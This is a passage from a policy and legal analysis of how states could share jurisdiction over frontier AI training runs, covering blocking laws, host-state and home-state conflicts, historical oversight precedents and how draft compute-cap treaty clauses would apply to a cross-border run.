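- the European Commission can permit a company to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests.

The regulation has had little effect on what companies do. Many large European firms left Iran in 2018 because they valued the American market more. Telekom Deutschland, a German telecommunications company whose group earned about half its turnover in the United States, ended its contracts with the Iranian bank Melli. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company may end such a contract without giving reasons, but must prove it had another motive if the evidence suggests it was obeying American sanctions. The court also told national judges to consider whether reinstating the contract would cost the company too much.

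The annex covers specific American sanctions, not chip controls. A data centre in Finland therefore does not break the regulation if it refuses a Chinese customer in order to comply with section 744.24, the American rule on remote access.

China gave its commerce ministry a similar power in January 2021, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). The ministry can order people not to comply with a foreign law, and anyone harmed by someone else's compliance can sue. It first used the power on 2 May 2026, when it forbade compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of trading in Iranian oil. The order also binds foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries and foreign nationals in China, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations*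 (2026). A month earlier, the government had widened its powers with regulations against what it considers improper foreign jurisdiction, according to White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* (2026).

Beijing still seems to use blocking orders sparingly. When the United States sanctioned two more Chinese companies over Cuba in November, the ministry reserved the right to respond but did not announce a second order, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct wrongful practices over sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026).

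The ministry could try the same approach against section 744.24. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) explains that the 2021 rules focus on foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from trading normally with companies in third countries. Tencent's reported deal to rent chips in Indonesia from Nscale, a British company, fits that description well. But a Chinese order would not make Nscale complete the deal, because Nscale needs Nvidia's next chips and a Chinese judgment would hurt it only if it had property or customers in China.

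### Who can stop a run

A company given opposite orders usually obeys the government that can do it more damage. For a training run, which government that is depends on what each state can physically or legally get hold of.

| State | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Cut the power, enter the building, seize the machines and any model stored on them, take over a local company | Reach staff, money or copies of the model abroad |
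| Home | Freeze the parent's accounts, prosecute its directors, forbid its nationals to work on the run | Enter the building or switch off the machines |
| Supplier | Withhold new chips, spare parts, repairs and software updates | Stop chips that already work, unless they need a new key |

The host state can act faster, since it could end a run in an afternoon by cutting off the electricity. The home state needs the company to obey, which could take days if the directors live there and much longer if they don't.

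Cutting off the supply of chips is a slow way to stop a training run, because a cluster wears out gradually. Meta reported in 2024 that hardware faults and other problems had interrupted the training of a Llama 3 model 419 times in 54 days, on about 16,000 chips. Even if each interruption had permanently destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost under 3% of them. A supplier that refused to replace chips would barely affect a 40-day run, though it could prevent the operator from building a larger cluster for the next one.

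The European turbine makers had the same experience in 1982. They could still use the American rotors they had received before the ban, but not those that General Electric had yet to ship.

Stopping a run is easier than forcing one to continue. A run needs a site, power, chips, money, engineers and the lab's code, so a state that controls any one of these can at least interrupt it, while a state that wants it to continue has to secure them all. France could order Dresser to deliver because the factory and its workers were in France, but few host states could force a frontier lab to continue a run.

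### Britain orders DeepMind to stop

Suppose the United Kingdom has renounced frontier AI and orders DeepMind Technologies Limited to stop work on a Gemini run above the limit. Alphabet tells DeepMind to continue.

Alphabet's instruction has no legal force against a British statute. As the owner, Alphabet could replace the company's directors, but British law would bind the new ones too. The government could ask a court for an injunction, and the court could fine the company or jail directors who ignored it. If the machines were in Britain, the government could also shut them down.

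If the data centres were in the United States, staff in California would probably continue the run and the model would still exist. Britain would have kept its own territory out of the run, but DeepMind would have lost much of its role in Gemini.

The government could go further and threaten Alphabet's advertising and cloud business in Britain. That would resemble the American denial orders of 1982, which punished companies for what they did abroad by cutting off trade they needed. Britain objected to those orders, and the United States could now make the same objection, because Google's work in California is on American territory and under an American company's control.

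The US government could also create a direct conflict. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to prioritise national defence contracts, and he might try to apply it to a model that the armed forces wanted. Congress could pass a blocking law forbidding Google to give its training logs to British officials. British ministers would struggle to call such a law illegitimate, because Britain's own 1980 act lets a minister forbid companies to hand over evidence to foreign authorities.

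### An American ban meets a Gulf host

Suppose Congress forbids American companies to train models abroad when OpenAI is halfway through a training run at Stargate UAE. The Emirati government orders the local operating company to keep the cluster running.

The Emirati courts could put an administrator in charge of that company, as the French court did with Fruehauf-France. The administrator would have the building, the power and the chips, but American citizens would have to stop work, wherever they were, and OpenAI would stop sending code and instructions from California. Without their help, the administrator would struggle to finish the run as OpenAI had planned.

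Stopping this way could leave the host state with a half-trained frontier model. Labs regularly save copies of a model during training so that they can restart after a fault, and some of these copies would be in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati government could seize one and give it to G42 to train further. The copy would be useless if it was encrypted and OpenAI kept the keys in the United States. An American ban should therefore require labs to protect or delete saved copies before they withdraw their staff.

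The United States would also be the supplier state, so it could end G42's permission to buy chips without a licence and refuse chips for the later phases of the campus. This threat would probably make the UAE give way. The UAE depends on American chips far more than Western Europe depended on American turbine parts, and it would be arguing alone, whereas Reagan faced most of his allies at once.

But giving way might only mean letting OpenAI leave. G42, which the ban would not cover, could then train its own model on the chips already in the buildings.

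### Ranking the claims

Customary law doesn't rank the host's claim and the home state's claim, but a treaty could. Each way of doing so has a cost.

If the host's order took precedence, companies would know whose law to follow, because data centres don't move. The state with the fastest means of stopping a run would also have the final say. The European Communities argued for something close to this in 1982. But a home state that gave up its authority to the host could no longer stop its lab from training in a host that permitted it. Britain, for example, would have to let an English lab exceed the limit in Abu Dhabi if Abu Dhabi allowed it.

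Giving the home state's orders priority would prevent that, but it would undermine the host's renunciation. If the UAE had renounced frontier AI and the United States had not, the UAE would have to let OpenAI train above the limit in Abu Dhabi whenever Washington approved. Few governments would accept that on their own territory. The parties would also need to agree on which state each company belongs to.

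A host state can obstruct the home state even without a claim to priority. After Rhodesia's white minority government declared independence from Britain in 1965, the UN Security Council banned oil sales to the country. South African subsidiaries of Western oil companies supplied it through intermediaries. When critics asked Mobil, an American company, what its South African affiliates knew, it replied that South African law made it a crime to send such information abroad. Rhodesia's oil consumption almost doubled in the 15 or so years after the declaration. A treaty that put the home state first would need to override such secrecy laws.

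Giving priority to the supplier's government would let one government cover many clusters, but that government has promised nothing and can change its policy. Priority would also encourage buyers to find other suppliers. In the early 1960s the United States got West Germany to cancel sales of wide pipe to the Soviet Union. In an anecdote that Perlow repeats, the American diplomat George Ball said the Soviet ambassador later thanked him because the cancellation had forced the Soviet Union to learn to make the pipe itself.

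The treaty could require governments to weigh the claims case by case instead of ranking them in a fixed order. By 1982, American courts had developed lists of factors to consider, such as where the conduct takes place, who the company is, how important each state's interests are and how much hardship the conflict causes. This flexible approach might have led Washington to hold back in the pipeline dispute. But each government tends to weigh its own interests more heavily, as when the European Communities applied the test and concluded that Europe's interest was "paramount". A tribunal would be more neutral, but a training run could finish long before most tribunals had appointed their judges.

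In a treaty renouncing training runs above a set limit, the best rule is probably that an order to stop overrides an order to continue. Any party that was the host or home state could halt a run above the limit, and no party could punish a company for obeying or use a blocking law against the order. The company would never face incompatible duties, because the treaty would remove the duty to continue. The rule also fits the power states have over a run, since several can stop one but hardly any can force one to finish.

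Its main drawback is that it gives every host and home state a veto. A government might delay a rival's lab by claiming that it had passed the limit, and the lab would lose money even if the claim was false. The treaty could limit the damage by allowing only a short suspension while inspectors checked the amount of computation, and by making a state pay for a baseless stop. A FLOP count is easier to check than a claim of vital interest, so such disputes should at least be possible to settle.

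The Rhodesian case offers some support for a shared rule. The Institut's report finds the argument for deferring to South Africa very weak, because the Council's sanctions bound South Africa as well. But Britain and the United States chose not to apply their own sanctions to subsidiaries outside Rhodesia, so neither used the priority it might have claimed. A treaty would therefore have to oblige the states to order a training run stopped, as well as protect companies that obey.

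A treaty rule ranking host-state and home-state orders would bind only the states that joined. If Britain and the UAE joined and the United States did not, the rule would settle a dispute over an English lab in Abu Dhabi but not the dispute over DeepMind, where Britain could still stop only the work in London.

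## How can host and home states share oversight of a foreign-run site?

The power to halt a run is of little use to the host and home states if neither knows what is happening at the site. Suppose the UK and the UAE have both renounced frontier AI, and an English lab rents a cluster in Abu Dhabi. Emirati police could enter the building but might not understand what they found, while British officials could demand the lab's records in London but could not enter the building. Governments have had similar problems with uranium plants, rocket launches and seabed mines, and have divided oversight in different ways.

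| Site | Who authorises it? | Who inspects it? | Who answers for a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| URENCO's uranium plants in Europe | Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, unanimously | European and IAEA inspectors | All three governments |
| URENCO's plant in New Mexico | The US regulator, using technology the three governments release | The US regulator, and the IAEA if it selects the plant | Mainly the United States |
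| Rocket Lab's launch site in New Zealand | New Zealand and the United States | US officials in closed areas, New Zealand officials elsewhere | Both, if a rocket causes damage |
| Deep seabed mine | The International Seabed Authority, if a state sponsors the company | The Authority, with the sponsor's help | The company, and the sponsor if it was careless |
| Data centre under foreign law (Saudi draft) | Saudi Arabia | Mostly the foreign state | Unsettled |

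### Three governments and one enrichment company

Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in the Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges together, through a joint company that became URENCO. The treaty's text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Britain already had nuclear weapons, and the other two had signed the NPT as non-nuclear states.

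A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the work and makes every decision unanimously. It approves the sites of major plants, exports of equipment and any transfer of the technology outside the three countries, and it can issue binding directives to the company. Each government can therefore block a plant on another's territory. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear community, and from the IAEA check the plants, and each government also sends officials to visit the others' sites.

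The three governments undertook "jointly and separately" to ensure that nothing from the project would help a non-nuclear state acquire nuclear weapons, so Britain and West Germany could not simply blame the Netherlands if Dutch officials were careless. A government can leave with a year's notice, but its duties on weapons, inspections and secrecy continue until the parties agree on a replacement.

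This structure did not prevent the project's worst failure. In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan worked for an Amsterdam subcontractor of the Dutch partner, and he took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. The committee could veto exports, but this did not stop an employee from copying documents. AI labs have the same weakness, because an employee can leave with their training methods without applying for an export licence.

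Unanimous approval suits a plant that will run for decades, but it would be slow for training runs that last 40 days, unless the governments approved a cluster and its limits once and let inspectors handle the individual runs.

### A host that may see the technology but not use it

The United States hosts URENCO's uranium enrichment plant in Eunice, New Mexico, and the three European governments supply the technology. The four governments settled the terms in a 1992 agreement, published in the Dutch treaty series as *Vestiging, bouw en exploitatie van een installatie voor de verrijking van uranium* (Tractatenblad, 1992).

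The Europeans' classified information goes first to the host's regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plant and must protect the information at least as well as the Europeans do. But the United States may not lower its secrecy level without their consent, use it for other purposes without their written permission, or pass the technology to a country outside the agreement.

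The agreement also limits the plant and its uranium to "peaceful, non-explosive purposes", so the United States, which has nuclear weapons, accepted a restriction on a plant on its own soil. *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility* (Garvey, 2012) is the Congressional Research Service's reply to Representative Edward Markey, who asked in 2012 whether this agreement and another with Euratom restricted the use of the plant's uranium.

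The United States also controls what information goes back to Europe. American law classifies much of the data the plant produces, and URENCO may receive only what it already knows from its European plants. A specialist approved by the regulator checks the data before they leave, and the regulator later audits a broad random sample.

If secrets leak, the United States must tell the Europeans without delay, but it alone decides whether to prosecute. The Europeans can offer evidence, and the United States must tell them the outcome.

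For a training cluster, the host's regulator could similarly read the lab's records under a duty of secrecy. Labs would trust some hosts less than others. The Emirati regulator answers to a government whose national security adviser controls G42, and G42 would benefit from seeing OpenAI's code. A thief can also copy a trained model far more easily than build a centrifuge from drawings. But a regulator that only has to count FLOP could work from the operator's billing and technical data, so it would need much narrower access than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has.

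### Several states answer for one rocket

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state responsible for its companies' activities in space, and Article VII adds liability for damage. The Liability Convention of 1972 uses the term "launching State" for any state that:

- launches a space object;
- procures the launch, for example by buying it;
- provides the territory or the facility.

A launching state must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft even if it was not at fault, but for damage in space only if it or its people were at fault. If there are several launching states, the victim can claim the full sum from any of them, and they then divide the cost among themselves. A separate convention requires them to choose one state to register the object.

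Suppose a Rocket Lab rocket carrying a Japanese government satellite takes off from New Zealand's Mahia Peninsula and falls on a house in Chile. New Zealand is a launching state because the rocket left from its territory, and Japan is one because it bought the launch. The United States is probably one too, since Rocket Lab's parent company is American. Chile could claim full compensation from New Zealand, which gives New Zealand a strong reason to supervise a company it doesn't own.

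No government has yet tested how this works with several launching states. In the best-known claim under the convention, Canada sought compensation after a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over its territory in 1978. The Soviet Union was the only launching state, and it paid C$3 million without admitting liability.

### American areas on a New Zealand launch site

Rocket Lab needs permission from both New Zealand and the United States to launch from Mahia, in New Zealand. Under a 2017 act, New Zealand licenses launches from its territory and issues a permit for each payload. The act also requires New Zealanders and New Zealand companies to get permission for launches abroad, so it covers the state's duties as both host and home. The US Federal Aviation Administration also licenses these launches. After a rocket failed in September 2023, Rocket Lab waited for the agency's approval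 before it flew from Mahia again.

The New Zealand Government's *Technology Safeguards Associated with United States Participation in Space Launches* sets out the rules New Zealand and the United States agreed in 2016 for handling American technology. New Zealand must provide segregated areas for the rockets and American satellites. Only people authorised by the US government control access to these areas, around the clock. American officials may inspect them at any time without notice, while New Zealand staff usually need an escort. New Zealand customs may open sealed containers of American equipment only under agreed procedures. If a rocket crashes, New Zealanders must return the debris without studying or photographing it.

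New Zealand keeps the power to refuse a launch. The United States must describe in writing what each American satellite does, in enough detail for New Zealand to decide whether the launch fits its own laws and policies. Either government can suspend or revoke its own licences if it finds that someone may have broken the agreement. If the United States revokes an export licence, New Zealand must let the equipment leave. A side arrangement sets out when New Zealand's agencies would need to use particular powers at the site, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade.

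The agreement also restricts New Zealand beyond the launch site. New Zealand must consult the United States before developing or acquiring large rockets of its own. Unless the two governments agree otherwise, it must also keep its licensees' facilities free of significant money, equipment and staff from countries outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control group. A supplier that attached similar terms to AI chips might ask a host to keep Chinese investors out.

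New Zealand is a useful example because it has its own renunciation, a 1987 law that makes the country a nuclear-free zone. Critics worry that American military satellites could draw it into nuclear operations. The Spinoff reported in 2019 that four out of five of Rocket Lab's launches from Mahia involved military payloads. It also found that, while the government was preparing its space law, officials warned the minister that the words "non-military" might rule out a "potentially valuable client base".

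Later in 2019 the government adopted a policy of refusing payloads that contribute to nuclear weapons programmes. When ministers apply it to an American satellite, they have to rely heavily on the American description. Some satellites also have several uses, so one that relays messages for weather forecasters at first could relay them for a nuclear command long after New Zealand has approved the launch.

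A host that licensed a cluster based on the home state's description would face a similar problem because an operator can switch from inference to training in an afternoon. The host would need continuing access to the operator's records. Without it, the home state would effectively decide whether the host had kept its promise.

### Sponsors on the seabed

The deep seabed beyond national waters has no host state. Sponsoring states share oversight of mining there with the International Seabed Authority, which was created by the Law of the Sea Convention and makes contracts with the mining companies. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (ITLOS, 2011), an advisory opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber, explains that the sponsor's duty of due diligence can rise as knowledge improves and is stricter for riskier work. On that reasoning, a host or home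 state should watch a run of 10^26 FLOP more closely than one of 10^25.

The sponsoring state must also act through laws, regulations and administrative measures. A contract with the company is not enough, according to ITLOS's summary, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011). New Zealand used a contract to authorise Rocket Lab's launches in 2016, before its space law was ready, as Scoop reported. This was lawful for rockets but would not have been enough for a seabed mine. If the seabed standard applied to AI, a host state that only wrote a FLOP limit into its lease with a lab would not meet it.

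A sponsoring state's liability is narrower than a launching state's. It pays only if it failed in its duties and that failure caused the damage, and the claimant has to prove the link. If the sponsor was diligent and the company can't pay, the victim may get nothing, so the Chamber suggested a trust fund. If a company has several sponsors, each is liable for the full amount, as with several launching states.

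A rule that requires damage would rarely apply to a training run. The Chamber added that a sponsor can commit a wrongful act without causing damage, and that customary law determines the consequences. A renunciation treaty should make exceeding the limit a breach in itself, so that other parties could object before anyone used the model.

The Chamber wanted all sponsoring states to have equal duties so that companies from rich countries would not set up subsidiaries in poorer ones to get lighter supervision, and it warned against sponsors "of convenience". The worry is realistic. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, sponsors a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that Canada does not sponsor. Nauru has the same duties as Germany but far fewer officials, although the Authority does much of the supervision.

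In 2025 The Metals Company found another way around the system by turning to the United States, which never joined the convention and claims the right to license its own citizens to mine in international waters, as Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) explains. That article's headline is premature, because the US ocean agency had only certified the application. Conservation groups sued over the first certification in September 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company expects a decision on an exploration licence and a mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

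Equal duties among members therefore cannot stop a company from moving to a state outside the treaty. A lab could move there too, but it would still need a data centre somewhere, and a host that had joined the renunciation could refuse it.

### Data centres under a foreign state's law

Saudi Arabia has proposed giving up some of its authority over data centres on its territory. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three types of hub, some of which would host a foreign entity's data and services under a foreign country's laws, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). People call such sites data embassies. The types differ in how much authority Saudi Arabia would keep:

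- In a private hub, a foreign government would be the sole operator (DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025)).
- In an extended hub, other companies could operate the site under shared oversight.
- In a virtual hub, an approved provider would host foreign customers' systems, and the law and enforcement of the customer's home country would apply, according to TransPerfect Legal's *Saudi Arabia’s Global AI Hub Law*.

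The law does not seem to be in force. Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation* predicted a final text in early 2026, but Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) described the draft as still under review in June. Part of the law's appeal was access to chips. In May 2025, Computer Weekly reported that analysts expected it to help the country obtain AI chips that the United States was then restricting.

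Suppose Saudi Arabia had renounced frontier AI before passing this law, and an American lab in a virtual hub then trained a model above the limit. American law has no such limit, so the home state's enforcement would not stop the run.

Saudi Arabia could not use the hub law as an excuse. An embassy is on the host's territory even though the host's police need permission to enter, and the same would presumably be true of a data embassy. If Saudi Arabia had promised to prevent large runs on its territory, it would still owe that duty to the other parties, but it would have given up its best means of fulfilling it. A tribunal following the reasoning of *Corfu Channel* might also be unsympathetic to a host that had agreed in advance not to check what happened at the site. Saudi Arabia might be excused only if its promise were limited to places under its jurisdiction, as in the Estonian example.

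Saudi Arabia could still grant the status safely if foreign law governed privacy, contracts and access to customers' data, while Saudi law kept the FLOP limit and a right of entry for international inspectors. Under a comparable rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, when one party runs a facility on another's territory, the state running it has the rights and duties of the inspected state, and the host must help inspectors reach it.

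A private hub would be less of a problem if the foreign government had also renounced frontier AI, because two states would then have promised to stop the run. The virtual hub is the riskiest type, because the applicable law would change with each customer. Saudi Arabia would have to check whether each customer's home state had joined the treaty, and Chinese, American and French customers might all use the same machines.

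### What would work in a data centre

The segregated areas at Mahia are probably the easiest feature to copy, because data centres already have fences, guards and locked halls. The home or supplier state could control access to the machines, while the host counted the chips as they arrived and measured the electricity entering the building. The host would also keep control of the power supply, which is outside the locked area.

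An electricity meter could rule out a large training run only at a small site. At the rates assumed earlier for H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP uses about 11 gigawatt-hours, which a one-megawatt site would take more than a year to consume. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would use that much in a little over two days, whether for training or inference, so someone has to see what is happening inside a large site.

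Uranium and rockets are easier to check than training runs. Inspectors can weigh uranium as it enters and leaves a plant, and they can find traces of enrichment on surfaces long afterwards. Foreign radars can detect a launch. A training run leaves only records and a model, and the lab controls both. Occasional visits would therefore work badly unless tamper-resistant equipment recorded the computation between them. The permanent American presence at the Mahia launch site is a better precedent than an annual audit.

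Launch licensing would also need some changes. Each launch has a date, so officials have an obvious time to approve or refuse it, but a customer can start training at any time on chips it already rents. The nearest equivalent to a launch date is the point at which a customer reserves enough chips to pass the limit within, say, 30 days. The operator would have to notify both governments before handing over the chips. The governments could then choose which of them keeps the register of runs, as launching states do for satellites.

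Shared responsibility would carry over to AI better than rules about damage. Investigators can often trace a piece of rocket to its launch, and ore has to pass through a port, but it may be impossible to prove that one model caused a particular harm. Under an agreement like the Treaty of Almelo, the other parties would not need that proof. If a run in Abu Dhabi passed the limit, they could hold both the UAE and the UK to their promises, and neither state could wait for the other to act. This is harsh on a host if the home state has withheld information from it, so a host's duty should depend on the access it has. A host that accepts locked data halls without asking for the records would still be responsible.

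Sponsorship would carry over least well to data centres, because they have no equivalent of the International Seabed Authority. Host states would have to fill that role by refusing large customers whose home states had not accepted responsibility for them.

An agreement would also need to cover what happens when cooperation ends. In New Zealand, controlled American equipment that remains after a project stops must be destroyed or removed in a way Washington approves. The main duties in the 1992 enrichment agreement last as long as the technology remains in the United States. Equivalent terms for a cluster in Abu Dhabi would cover the chips and any saved copies of a partly trained model, which the next tenant could otherwise use to continue the run.

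## How would each treaty wording treat the same training run?

No treaty yet limits the size of AI training runs, but researchers have drafted several that would. The drafts cover thresholds, chips and inspections in detail but are much vaguer about which runs each state must stop. Shared oversight of a cluster in Abu Dhabi would depend on that division of responsibility.

### What the published drafts require

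The longest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects AI much smarter than humans to be catastrophic if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025; republished in conference proceedings, July 2026) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22 FLOP, and ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models.

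*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same limits and nearly the same wording on jurisdiction. The main difference is that an international agency would run the system, under a council of fifteen states. The drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law".

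*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) also sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but each party would prohibit possessing and using AI systems above the limit as well as developing them. Anyone developing or using a system above 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules.

| Draft | Operative words | Foreign lab on a party's territory | Party's own lab abroad |
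|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" | Covered | Depends on what "jurisdiction" means |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | The same | Covered | Depends on what "jurisdiction" means |
| Miotti | "undertakes to prohibit" | Probably covered | Unclear |

None of these drafts expressly mentions foreign firms operating in a state's territory or a state's own firms operating abroad. The first omission matters little, because a data centre is within the host state's jurisdiction whoever runs it. Firms abroad are a harder case, because jurisdiction can rest on nationality as well as territory, and none of the drafts lists "jurisdiction" among its definitions.

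The text by Scher and colleagues supports both readings. Article I requires each party to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". If "jurisdictions" meant only territory, the word would add nothing to "borders". But the same article mentions "non-Party states and jurisdictions", where the word seems to mean places. This may refer to Taiwan, which the commentary suggests could accept the rules without signing. The commentary also uses the word for the place where chips are located. A government that didn't want to control its labs abroad could cite these passages to argue that the treaty doesn't require it to.

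One provision of Article IV is too broad if read literally. It requires a party that "discovers" a run above the limit to report and halt it, wherever it is. If British officials found such a run in a state outside the agreement, Britain would have to halt it, but under the *Lotus* judgment it could not do so without that state's consent. The provision presumably covers only runs within the party's own jurisdiction, but "jurisdiction" is undefined.

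Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. If a non-member allowed a banned run anyway, parties could impose sanctions and visa bans, then sabotage the project and, as a last resort, attack the hardware. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, parties don't have to enforce the ban on non-members, but must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to do so.

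This combination would have an odd result if an English lab trained above the limit in a state that had not joined. The agreement would allow other members to bomb the data centre as a last resort, but it would not clearly oblige Britain to order the lab to stop.

The draft's clearest rule on cross-border work concerns research. Article VIII bars parties from assisting banned research, for example by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying chips for it. Scher and colleagues say they had in mind cases such as a company in one jurisdiction hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The rule covers research into matters such as better training methods and more efficient chips, not a large training run that uses existing methods. If it did apply to training runs, it would cover almost everyone involved in one.

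Miotti's main ban does not specify where or to whom it applies, so a literal reader might think that each party had to prohibit large AI systems everywhere. A government that wanted a narrower duty could cite the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), under which a treaty normally binds a state in respect of its own territory. Another article of Miotti's draft makes each state responsible for regulating developers who act under its "jurisdiction", but does not define the word.

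The ban on possession and use would make training abroad less attractive even on a narrow reading. If an English lab trained a model in Abu Dhabi, Britain would have to stop the lab from bringing the model home or selling access to it in Britain. But the ban would burden Britain far more than a limit on training, because Britain would also have to ban the use of every existing model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that there were already between 50 and 100 of these by mid-2025.

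### Certifying states

A different proposal relies on trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an international organisation should certify states, rather than firms or AI projects, when their oversight of civilian AI meets common standards. National regulators would deal with local firms, so states with leading labs would have less reason to fear foreign inspectors learning the labs' secrets.

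Participating states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips. Trager and colleagues add that a state might have to adopt such restrictions to be certified itself. A state that kept trading freely with uncertified states would then risk its own certificate, so governments would have to cooperate to avoid enforcing the rule, rather than to enforce it as is usual with international rules.

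The proposal gives host states a practical reason to regulate foreign labs. A Gulf state without a certificate could lose its chip supply and some of its customers. The import ban's effect on an English lab that trained there is less certain. If the model counted as coming from the Gulf, the lab could not use it in goods for certified markets. If it counted as British because the lab is, the lab could train in an uncertified state and still sell in certified ones, unless Britain lost its certificate for allowing this.

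### One run under four clauses

This section compares possible treaty wordings using one hypothetical training run. A lab is incorporated in state R, which has renounced frontier AI, and most of its staff work there. Its parent company is in state H. The lab rents a data centre in host state G and trains a model there with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, on chips whose export state S controls. The run uses 50 times the treaty limit, which is 10^24 FLOP, as in the drafts.

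An English lab that had a Californian parent and trained in Abu Dhabi on Nvidia chips would fit this description, except that the United States would be both H and S. At the rate assumed earlier, a run on 35,000 GB300 chips would pass the limit within ten hours and finish in about 20 days.

The treaty could contain any of these clauses:

- Territorial clause: each party must prohibit and prevent runs above the limit on its territory.
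- Citizens clause: the territorial duty, plus a duty to forbid the party's own citizens to carry out such runs anywhere.
- Companies clause: the territorial duty, plus a duty to stop such runs anywhere by companies that are incorporated in the party or controlled from it.
- Assistance clause: the companies clause, plus a duty to stop the party's nationals and companies, and anyone on its territory, from knowingly helping such a run anywhere.

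The next table assumes that training takes place where the chips are and that R has joined the treaty. The two middle columns also assume that H and S have not joined, and the last two list the duties H and S would have if they joined.

| Clause | Who must act if G has not joined? | Who must act if G has joined? | Added duty if H joins | Added duty if S joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | Nobody | G | None | None |
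| Citizens | R, against its citizens on the project | G, and R against its citizens | H, against its citizens on the project | S, against any of its citizens on the project |
| Companies | R | G and R | H, because the parent controls the lab | None |
| Assistance | R, against the lab and its helpers | G and R | H, against the parent and its helpers | S, against suppliers who know about the run |

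Under the territorial clause, whether any state must stop the run depends on whether G has joined. If it has not, the lab's engineers can launch the run from R, and R has no duty to stop them. R could even pay for the run, as West Germany could have paid for a bomb factory in France under its 1954 pledge.

If the treaty also counted directing a run as training, R would have to act even under this clause, unless the parent's staff in H took over launching and monitoring it.

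The citizens clause follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, so R would have to prosecute its own citizens on the project but would not have to stop the lab. The clause would be awkward to apply to large AI teams. Scher and colleagues note that Google's report on Gemini 1.5 lists 1,135 contributors. A lab that size could probably run the project with staff who are not citizens of R.

Under the companies clause, R has to order the lab to stop, and it can enforce the order at home, where the managers, the bank accounts and most of the engineers are.

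The assistance clause also covers people who do not work for the lab. R would have to stop a bank from lending money for the run, or a freelance engineer from preparing the data, if they knew what the money or data was for. If S had joined, it would have to stop its chip companies from supplying the data centre once they knew about the run. That would make little difference to a 20-day run on chips already in the building.

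### Two ways around the clauses

The next table covers two variations. In the first, the lab moves its registration to H before the run starts but leaves its staff in R. In the second, it stays in R and splits the run over 60 sites in G, each doing about 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the treaty applies its limit to each site separately. The table again assumes that H and S have not joined, and all but its last row concern R's duties.

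| Clause | Original run | Lab re-incorporates in H | Run split over 60 sites, limit per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Citizens | R must act against its citizens | R must act against its citizens | No duty |
| Companies | R must act against the lab | Depends on the meaning of "controlled from" | No duty |
| Assistance | R must act against the lab and its helpers | R must act against staff and helpers in R | No duty |
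| Host state G, if it has joined, under any clause | G must act | G must act | No duty |

Once the lab re-incorporates outside R, the companies clause requires R to act only if the lab is still controlled from there. If control means owning most of the shares, H is responsible. If it means making the main decisions, R could still be responsible, because the lab's managers never moved. A treaty that left "controlled" undefined would give R an easy excuse to do nothing.

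The citizens clause is weaker against the original run but works better here, because engineers don't change nationality when their employer changes its registration. The assistance clause also still applies after the move, because it covers anyone who works on the run from R, whatever company employs them. R might then stop the work of the lab's main office, but the run could continue if the parent had enough engineers in H.

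A lab can leave a member state much faster than a state can leave the treaty. A state would have to give 12 months' notice to leave the agreement by Scher and colleagues and six months' to leave Miotti's treaty, but a lab can re-incorporate elsewhere without giving the other parties any notice. Keeping R responsible for some years after a lab leaves, as suggested earlier, would help. If H had joined, the lab would gain nothing by moving there, because the companies clause would require H to stop it.

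The split run falls outside all four clauses because each site stays below 10^24 FLOP. No state would have to act, even if every state had joined the treaty. Each site would need about 750 H100 chips running at 35% of peak speed for 37 days. Any number of sites above 50 would keep the lab under the limit. Training one model across distant sites is harder than training it in one building, because the machines have to keep exchanging updates, but it would be worth some extra effort if it made the run legal.

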